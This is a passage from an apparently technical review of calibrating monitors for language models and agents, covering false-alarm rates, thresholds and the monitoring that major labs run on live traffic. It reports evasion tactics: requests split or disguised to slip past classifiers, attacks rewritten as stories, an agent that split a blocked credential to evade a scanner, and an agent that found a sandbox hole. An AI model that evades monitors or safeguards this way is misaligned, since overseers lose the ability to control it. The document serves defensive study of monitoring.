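AUROC depends on every pair of good and bad cases, but detection at a low false-alarm rate depends on the few good cases with the highest scores. Suppose 10% of good cases score above every bad case and the other 90% score below every bad case. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags 5% of good cases detects no bad cases.

Gao found a similar result on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and calls the sample insufficient, but zero of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate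 of at most about 9%.

Part of the contrast arises because the AUROC describes single attempts, while a case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts crosses the threshold. A case with ten attempts has up to ten chances to cause a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher. At the 5% setting, a monitor that used only the visible text detected 36% of bad cases with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. An operator should therefore calibrate with the same number of retries that the live system allows.

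The monitor with the best AUROC can also be the wrong choice. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank cases well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. This test was exploratory, and a version trained for the 5% setting did much worse than the original, so the method isn't reliable.

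### New cases that differ from the old

On AgentDojo, the threshold for the 10% setting was the fifth-highest score among 100 good calibration cases, so it should flag about 5% of new good cases on average. Of 75 good test cases, the probe alone flagged 14 (19%) and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets used different user tasks, which may explain the extra false alarms. More calibration cases from the same tasks as the original calibration set would probably not have prevented them.

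False alarms can also cluster in one kind of task, as in the earlier example of medical chats. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor flagged 2 of the 75 good cases, but both involved the messaging program Slack, where the false-alarm rate was 14%.

### An agent talked into leaking a secret

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) studied a Qwen3-32B agent holding a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the first agent shared it in 38 of 89 test episodes. Before each call to the model, a probe scored how likely the next output was to contain the secret.

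Raghav first set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in ordinary episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. On the test episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82%). It flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent kept refusing, which is close to the 5% target. But the median refusing episode had 23 calls, and 59% of refusing episodes had at least one flag. A reviewer could check single calls at this setting, but stopping the agent at the first flag would end most of these harmless episodes.

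If the monitor may stop only about one refusing episode in twenty, the threshold has to be much higher. At that threshold, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%) by the first leak. Even this figure is optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off.

A threshold set on the probe's training episodes to stop 5% of refusing episodes stopped 29% of them in the test set. The probe probably overfit, giving refusing episodes lower scores in training than in new data. Calibrating on separate episodes, as E-valuator does, avoids this mismatch. By the sample-size rule, certifying a 5% limit would take at least 59 refusing episodes, but the test set had 51.

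Combining evidence would probably not have helped much. In development, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53 for whether the episode would ever leak. Early scores therefore contain almost no information that a running belief could accumulate. Stopping the agent only when a second, text-based detector agreed caught 9 leaking episodes instead of 10.

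The probe also seems to detect disclosure more than rule-breaking. It flagged 97 to 100% of calls in which the agent shared the value right after reading it, whether or not the operator allowed the sharing. In a workplace where agents often pass values to each other legitimately, the false-alarm rate could be far higher than in these tests.

### How much warning the first alert gives

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on recorded agent runs to estimate the probability that a run will fail within a chosen number of steps. They used the conformal method described earlier to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. The detection rate averaged 56 to 93% across four benchmarks.

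On τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, the false-alarm rate on new runs was 10.8 to 13.1%, depending on how far ahead the network had to predict. All 18 trained versions exceeded the limit, but they shared one calibration set and one test set, each with 718 successful runs, so this is weaker evidence of a shift than 18 independent results would be. The combined sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so one unlucky split could account for much of the excess.

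The warning time varied much more than the false-alarm rate. On τ²-Bench, the version that predicted failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failing runs, with 17% of the run still to go on average. The version that predicted eventual failure caught 88%, with 55% still to go. These averages count a missed failure as no warning. A simple anomaly detector caught every failing run on three of the benchmarks, so an operator comparing only detection rates would have preferred it, but its first alerts came with only 4 to 8% of the run left.

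The test runs were new, but every task in them also appeared in the training data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. The AgentDojo result suggests that false-alarm rates could change considerably in those cases.

### Precision when bad cases are rare

A low base rate reduces precision even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this effect in programs that check finished reference lists for fabricated or wrong citations. The same arithmetic applies to online monitors.

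GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of false citations and 41.1% of genuine ones. Because 54% of the benchmark's citations are false, about 71% of GPT-5.1's flags were correct. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic rate of false citations in papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, GPT-5.1 would flag 167 false citations and about 4,030 genuine ones out of 10,000, so 4% of its flags would be correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise independent checker, the figure would be about 16%, because it flagged only 5% of genuine citations, but it also missed more than half of the false ones.

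Giving GPT-5.1 access to publication databases raised its detection rate to 97% and its false-alarm rate to 48%, so its precision at a 2% base rate stayed at 4%. The model tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. Flagging a citation only when several databases had no match would make better use of the same lookups.

The false-alarm rates were also unstable. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, probably because many of them appeared after its training data ended. At that rate, even perfect detection would give a precision of only 2.6%. Claude Opus 4.7's false-alarm rate on the original benchmark rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, which Kim and colleagues attribute to drift in the hosted service. An operator who uses a hosted classifier should therefore recheck the threshold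 regularly, even if the traffic stays the same.

### When an intervention helps

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple test of whether acting on alarms improves an agent's results. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. Then

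> change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the intervention helps only if

> p > d ÷ (r + d)

This has the same form as the cost-based alert threshold. The harm from a false alarm is the damage to good tasks, and the benefit of a correct alert is the rescue of bad ones.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the estimated probability of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. On HotpotQA, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at about 70%. The critic's AUROC was lower for MiniMax, at 0.90, but the researchers attribute most of the drop in success to how poorly that model handles interruptions.

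On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the same critic helped slightly. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, slightly below the observed 89%, which implies a small gain. In the full test, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the best of four setups. A pilot like this takes little compute, but only five or six of the 50 tasks succeed at an 89% failure rate, so the 56% estimate is very uncertain.

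Averages over tasks can also hide differences in how much intervening helps at particular moments. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out that two situations with the same probability of failure can differ in whether intervening helps. An agent may be about to fail because of a mistake it can still undo, or because the task has become impossible. They replayed agents to the same point, tried different actions from there, and trained a monitor to predict the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure. This reduced regret (the value lost by not choosing the best action) from 0.51 to 0.09 on ALFWorld, but the gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small. A single threshold on the belief works best when an alert helps about equally in all bad cases.

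### Re-decoding in a small model

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) uses alarms to repair a model's reasoning during generation. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, stored at low precision to save memory. The monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens for uncertainty, repetition and sudden changes in confidence. It compares each score with those at similar positions in reference solutions, then accumulates the evidence with a rule like CUSUM. After an alarm, the system regenerates the text from an earlier point, with a penalty on repetition.

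They tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with three solutions per problem. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4%, a gain of 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.8), and the number of generated tokens rose by 5%. The repair corrected 53 wrong answers (7.8% of failures) and made 28 right answers wrong (3.4% of successes). The break-even failure rate is therefore 30%, well below the actual 45%. Intervening at random times did not improve accuracy, but those interventions were also less than half as frequent.

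The response to the alarm mattered at least as much as the alarm. In one of the three runs, the researchers applied different repairs to the same 107 solutions that had triggered an alarm. Accuracy was 55.2% without any repair and 56.8% after going back a fixed 1,024 tokens. It was 52.2% after going back and applying only the repetition penalty, so a good monitor would have looked harmful with that repair.

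The gain did not carry over to Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, where accuracy was 16.7% without the monitor and 16.6% with it. With a recalibrated threshold, the monitor intervened on only 4.6% of solutions, compared with 22.6% on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that most errors on Omni-MATH occur because the model lacks the ability to solve the problem, so a second attempt does not help, but the threshold may also have been too strict.

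Ettifouri and colleagues describe their threshold as an empirical setting with no guarantee on false alarms. On MATH-500, they chose it so that 3 of 62 healthy development solutions (4.8%) triggered an alarm. With so few solutions, that count is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 12%.

### A break-even false-alarm rate from robotics

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms a monitor can raise before its interventions waste more time than they save. The study used simulated robot arms, not language-model conversations, but the calculation applies to any monitor that stops a task and restarts it. Such a monitor saves time when it stops a failing attempt early, but a false alarm discards the work so far and requires a reset and another attempt.

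They measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had hardly moved for a while. It caught 88% of failing attempts, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each correct alarm saved just 0.09 resets. Each false alarm cost 1.24. With 13.7% of attempts failing, the savings and costs balance at

> break-even false-alarm rate = (0.137 × 0.88 × 0.09) ÷ (0.863 × 1.24) ≈ 1.0%

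The researchers had set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. About 66% of the alarms were correct, but 93% had to be correct for acting on them to be worthwhile. Acting on them was therefore worse than ignoring the monitor, by 0.08 resets per completed task. With a second robot policy, the false-alarm rate was 7.04%, while the break-even rate was 0.45%. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would have needed a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.0 to 3.3% to break even.

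Another monitor, which read the robot policy's internal activations, ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 26.5% on new data. An increase like this can make a useful monitor harmful, though here even 5% would have been too high for the monitor to be useful.

When an alarm triggered a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing on the two main robot policies. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimize cost on validation data, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the test data. On deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often, stopping early reduced costs in three of six tests of the activation-based monitor.

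Every failed attempt in these simulations ran out of time, so missing a failure wasted only the remaining steps. If each correct alarm had saved a full reset, the first monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 11%, and its actual rate of 7.25% would have been acceptable.

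## What reports from live systems show

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all monitor real use of their models. The monitors in the reports discussed here use averages, maxima or a second model that reads the whole record. None of the reports describes a monitor that updates an explicit belief from a base rate, an onset rate and likelihoods. Anthropic gives a flag rate on real traffic, but none of the reports gives the share of alerts that reviewers confirmed.

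### How deployed monitors combine scores

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closest to a running belief. At every token, it estimates the log-odds that the exchange is harmful given the text so far, and the monitor keeps a moving average of these estimates. Averaging avoids the double counting described earlier, because if every token has log-odds of 1, the average stays at 1 however long the reply is.

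The probe's training also makes its output hard to interpret as a probability. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The labels cover whole exchanges, so an ordinary training loss would push the probe's output toward 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. This should reduce early false alarms, but an output of 20% does not necessarily mean that one in five such exchanges is harmful. An operator would have to recalibrate the output before setting a threshold based on the relative harm of false alarms and missed detections.

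Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running on Gemini. They compared several ways of combining token scores on very long prompts. Averaging a linear probe's scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the scores from a short request. Taking the highest value of a moving average missed only 1.7%, but it flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe they selected uses the highest weighted average over any ten neighboring tokens. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and 11% of the harmless security conversations. The last percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 security conversations, but the difference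 between 75% and 11% is too large to be due to chance.

The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and escalates. It scores a conversation by its most suspicious ten-token window and doesn't add up evidence from several mildly suspicious passages, so it depends on the model's activations to reflect the connection between them.

OpenAI uses other models to monitor its agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the entire record of an agent's work for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer system for monitoring training and evaluation runs. Classifiers first read activations at every token and escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's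 actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Neither post describes a monitor that keeps a running probability from step to step.

A smaller company reports using a Bayesian filter in production, but for forecasting rather than for alerts about a hidden bad state. Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, used a Kalman filter, which tracks a quantity on a continuous scale, to forecast a health score for software agents eight hours ahead. Over 15 days, a simpler exponential method forecast the score substantially better. Liu explains that the Kalman filter assumed a stable process and tended to predict steady or rising health, while the score fell in 76.8% of cases. This is weak evidence about alerting because the target was a composite of 20 signals, not a confirmed failure. The exponential method also predicted the direction of change correctly only 76.8% of the time, no better than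 always predicting a fall. Still, the result shows that a wrong assumption about how the state changes can make a filter less accurate than a simpler method.

### Thresholds and responses

Kramár and colleagues publish the most detail about how they chose a threshold. They minimized a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, one missed attack counts more than one false alarm, despite its smaller weight. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, raising the false-alarm rate by 1 percentage point breaks even when it cuts the share of missed attacks by 10 points. That is 999 more false alarms for 10 more attacks caught, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms. If only one prompt in 100,000 is an attack,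 missing it counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

The same researchers also tested a system with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

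Anthropic's system has one threshold for sending an exchange to a second classifier and another for refusing. The refusal decision uses a weighted average of the log-odds from the probe (55%) and the classifier (45%). In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did, which helps explain why the combination worked better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues set their research thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The main text of their paper doesn't give the production thresholds.

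OpenAI describes how it responds to alerts in more detail than the thresholds that trigger them. On products that use its frontier models, OpenAI may block a suspicious output, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement, which takes repeat behavior into account. Evidence therefore accumulates across an account, but OpenAI weighs it by judgment instead of a stated formula. For long-running agents used internally, the monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to inspect it. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

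For training and evaluation runs, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects something. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They therefore pause when in doubt, which makes sense if a breach is much worse than an interrupted run. An hour can still pass between detection and a pause, which is long given that one of OpenAI's agents took only about an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

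| Monitor | How it combines evidence | Response | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Moving average of token scores | Second classifier, then refusal | 5.5% escalated, 0.05% flagged |
| Google DeepMind, probe selected in research on Gemini | Highest average over ten tokens | Language model judges uncertain cases | Not given |
| OpenAI, training and evaluation runs | Token classifiers, then investigators that read the full sequence | Alert to staff, then a pause if doubt remains | Not given |
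| OpenAI, long-running agents | Monitor reads the whole record | Pause, then the user decides | Not given |

A monitor's detection rate applies only to the runs it reads, so coverage matters too. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring of internal coding agents, long sessions and frontier training did not extend to every run that used tools. Its new system covers all tool-using training and evaluation for its more capable models, and takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it monitors. For its model Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all agentic use.

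### What a flag rate reveals

Anthropic measured its flag rate in a silent run on live traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges therefore ended in a flag.

If harmful queries are rare, a flag rate of 0.05% means that at most about 0.05% of harmless queries can have triggered a flag, and this limit can be calculated without labels. Precision could still vary widely. At that rate, 100,000 queries would produce 50 flags, and precision would be 2% if one of the flagged queries was harmful and 50% if 25 were.

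Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the first version of the system, but the first figure is per query and the second is per conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, across 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. If conversations averaged ten queries, a rate of 0.05% per query could reach 0.5% per conversation. Cunningham and colleagues also give production refusal rates of 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design and 0.036% for an intermediate one. The final system takes far less compute to run than either, but these figures don't show a sevenfold drop in refusals.

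To look for missed detections, Anthropic paid people to attack the system. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the intermediate system. At the intermediate system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. More reassuringly, nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But attempts by paid attackers can't show what share of real harmful exchanges the system misses.

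### A rule that live data overturned

Live data can also show that a rule was wrong from the start. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) studied 347 runs of an agent that handled programming, web searches and documents. Deng labeled each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and wrote seven rules for detecting runs in trouble. When a rule fires, the system adds a warning to the agent's instructions, but the agent may ignore the warning.

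One rule fired at 12 steps and was meant to stop long runs, on the assumption that they were failing. Deng switched it off after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all runs. These rates give a long run a likelihood ratio of about 0.33 for failure, so passing 15 steps cut the odds of failure to about a third.

This correction rests on few failures. A success rate of 97.4% could come from as few as 38 long runs with one failure, and the true failure rate could then be as high as 14%, about twice the overall rate. Deng also gives an average length of 8.7 steps for all 347 runs, but averages of 22.2 and 14.0 for the two periods that make up the whole set. These figures can't all be right if they count the same steps. The data give good reason to remove the rule, but weaker reason to treat length as a sign of success.

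The finding may not apply to other agents either. In 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, which repairs software, Deng found that failed runs averaged 30 steps and successful ones 16. A rule that flags long runs might work well there.

Once a monitor acts on its alerts, its records become hard to interpret. Deng reports that the rule against long runs fired on 43 tasks and all 43 succeeded. All of these alerts could be false alarms, or some of the warnings could have prevented failures. Runs in which any rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time and the others 86.8%, but runs with an alert would have a higher success rate even if the warnings had no effect, because a rule that needs 12 steps can fire only on runs that last that long. Deng notes that the runs without an alert were mostly short, simple tasks, and that the failures among them came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply.

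Deng's system nevertheless uses this comparison to adjust its thresholds, so it may make rules stricter for the wrong reason. After Deng introduced the rules, success rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, but the 95% interval for that change runs from about −1 to +13 percentage points, and the tasks may also have changed. Randomly withholding half the warnings would show much more clearly whether they help.

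### Missed cases among unflagged conversations

Reviewers mostly read flagged conversations, so nearly all the labels an operator collects come from those conversations. An operator who estimated the detection rate from them alone would get 100%, because every harmful conversation in the sample had a flag. A filter fitted to such data would give the absence of a flag a likelihood ratio of zero, so a single unflagged turn would reduce its estimated probability of harm to zero.

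OpenAI's account of its long-running agents has a milder form of this problem. OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. However, the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehavior, which left fewer chances to expose a miss. OpenAI also observed no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but it would not have observed any that both the monitor and the users missed.

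Reviewers can estimate how much harm a monitor misses by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but they need a very large sample when harm is rare. Suppose a service has a million conversations, the monitor flags 500, and reviewers confirm that 200 of those are harmful. They then read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm. The rate of harm among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 conversations, so the monitor's detection rate could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

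Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes better use of reviewers' time. In a system like Anthropic's, the obvious exchanges to sample are those that the probe escalated and the second classifier cleared. Suppose there are 55,000 of these, and reviewers find three harmful ones in a random 1,500. That implies about 110 missed cases in this group. A sample of 1,500 from all unflagged traffic would include only about 83 exchanges from the group, and probably none of its harmful ones. The operator still has to read some low-scoring conversations, because an attack that fools the probe completely never reaches the second classifier.

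An automated judge can reduce the reading. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for evaluating AI systems, describes a way to combine many cheap automated labels with a few human ones:

> estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on unlabeled cases − judge's average on human-labeled cases)

Suppose the judge rates 1.5% of 10,000 unflagged conversations as harmful. On another 200 that people labeled too, the judge rates 2% as harmful and the people rate 1%. With a weight of 1 on the judge's ratings, the estimate is 1% + 1.5% − 2%, or 0.5%. The human labels correct the judge's bias, and the large sample reduces the effect of an unusual sample of 200. If the judge and the people rarely agree, the best weight is close to zero and the judge adds little. With harms this rare, one batch of human labels may contain no harmful cases.

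### Users and agents that adapt

Attackers change their methods once a monitor starts blocking them. People testing Anthropic's earlier classifiers hid a harmful question by splitting it across the functions of a program and having the model reassemble it. Others got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that a classifier given only the output would not flag it. Cunningham and colleagues responded with classifiers that evaluate the output together with the input.

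Evading a monitor can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. A monitor that forces attackers to use such methods may therefore reduce harm even when it fails to detect them. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

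Attackers' adaptation also changes the likelihoods. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded short attacks, but 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.09 for the plain attacks and 0.43 for the rewritten ones. A filter fitted to plain attacks would still treat the absence of a flag as strong evidence against an attack after attackers had learned to avoid the probe.

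The monitored model can adapt to the monitor, too. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the agent after detecting an access credential in its code, so the agent split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them when the program ran. If a monitor scores single actions, its scores depend on what the agent has learned about it, which violates the filter's assumption that scores depend only on the hidden state.

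### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

Security operations centers, where analysts check alerts about possible intrusions, have long reviewed rare threats. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst there would see about one real attack every 208 eight-hour working days.

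Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming for those marked severe and relying too much on the software's severity scores. Each habit in effect raises the alert threshold without anyone deciding to, and an attacker can exploit this.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as a state in which at least one of three quantities exceeds what the site can tolerate: the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, or the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The evidence that accuracy falls is weaker than the evidence for the volume of alerts because it comes largely from analysts' own accounts.

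If reviewers do become less accurate as they tire, a more sensitive monitor can lead them to stop fewer harmful cases. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alerts a day, ten of them correct, and reviewers recognize 95% of the correct ones. They stop an average of 9.5 harmful cases a day. A lower threshold produces 400 alerts, 12 of them correct, but the tired reviewers now recognize only 75% of those and stop nine. A comparison that counted only correct alerts would favor the lower threshold. An operator could measure the change in reviewer accuracy by mixing known cases into the queue at different times of day. The review budgets discussed earlier should then depend on how many alerts people can judge well, which may be fewer than they can open.

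### Drift in the traffic and the model

The flag rate can rise because harmful use has increased or because harmless conversations are triggering more alerts. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of conversations, with 0.01% correct alerts and 0.04% false ones, and the rate then doubles to 0.10%. If harmful use caused the whole increase, it rose sixfold and precision rose from 20% to 60%. If false alerts caused it, precision fell to 10%. The first case calls for raising the assumed base rate and adding reviewers, and the second calls for recalibration. Reviewing 50 random flagged conversations from before the change and 50 from after it would usually show which has happened.

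Model updates are a predictable cause of such changes. Anthropic's probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a new model needs a newly trained probe and new thresholds, even if the users and the second classifier stay the same. Running the new monitor silently at first lets the operator measure its flag rate and review a sample before it interrupts anyone. It also avoids the problem in Deng's data, because the alerts can't affect the outcomes. But a silent run can't show how attackers will respond to refusals, because they never meet one. The audits of thresholds on new data, described earlier, are another reason to repeat the silent run after every major update.

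*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring the service as a whole for less predictable changes. Each interaction produces a score for some property, such as calibration, refusals or agreement with human corrections. The operator estimates how the score normally behaves and applies a change-detection rule such as CUSUM to the stream. An alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The operator may also have to suspend guarantees based on the old calibration data and rebuild them. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it.

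Suppose a service normally has 500 flags a day and the rate rises by 10%. If flags arrive independently, each day after the change adds about 2.4 units of evidence. With one false alarm per 1,000 days on average, Lorden's bound gives a detection delay of about three days. A service with five flags a day would need about the same time to detect a doubling. Real flags cluster by user, weekday and news event, so the true delays would be longer unless the model of normal traffic accounts for this clustering. Xie therefore suggests looking for changes in how each score depends on the past.

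The choice of statistic matters as much as the amount of data. GLIDE describes a monitor that averages the error rate over all batches since launch and raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on that average passes a limit. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm within a preset level, but a long stable history slows detection. If the error rate is 2% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 10%, the average takes 17 more weeks to pass a limit of 4%, and the lower bound takes longer still. After only ten stable weeks, the average would pass the limit in four weeks. GLIDE suggests averaging over recent batches when quick detection matters.
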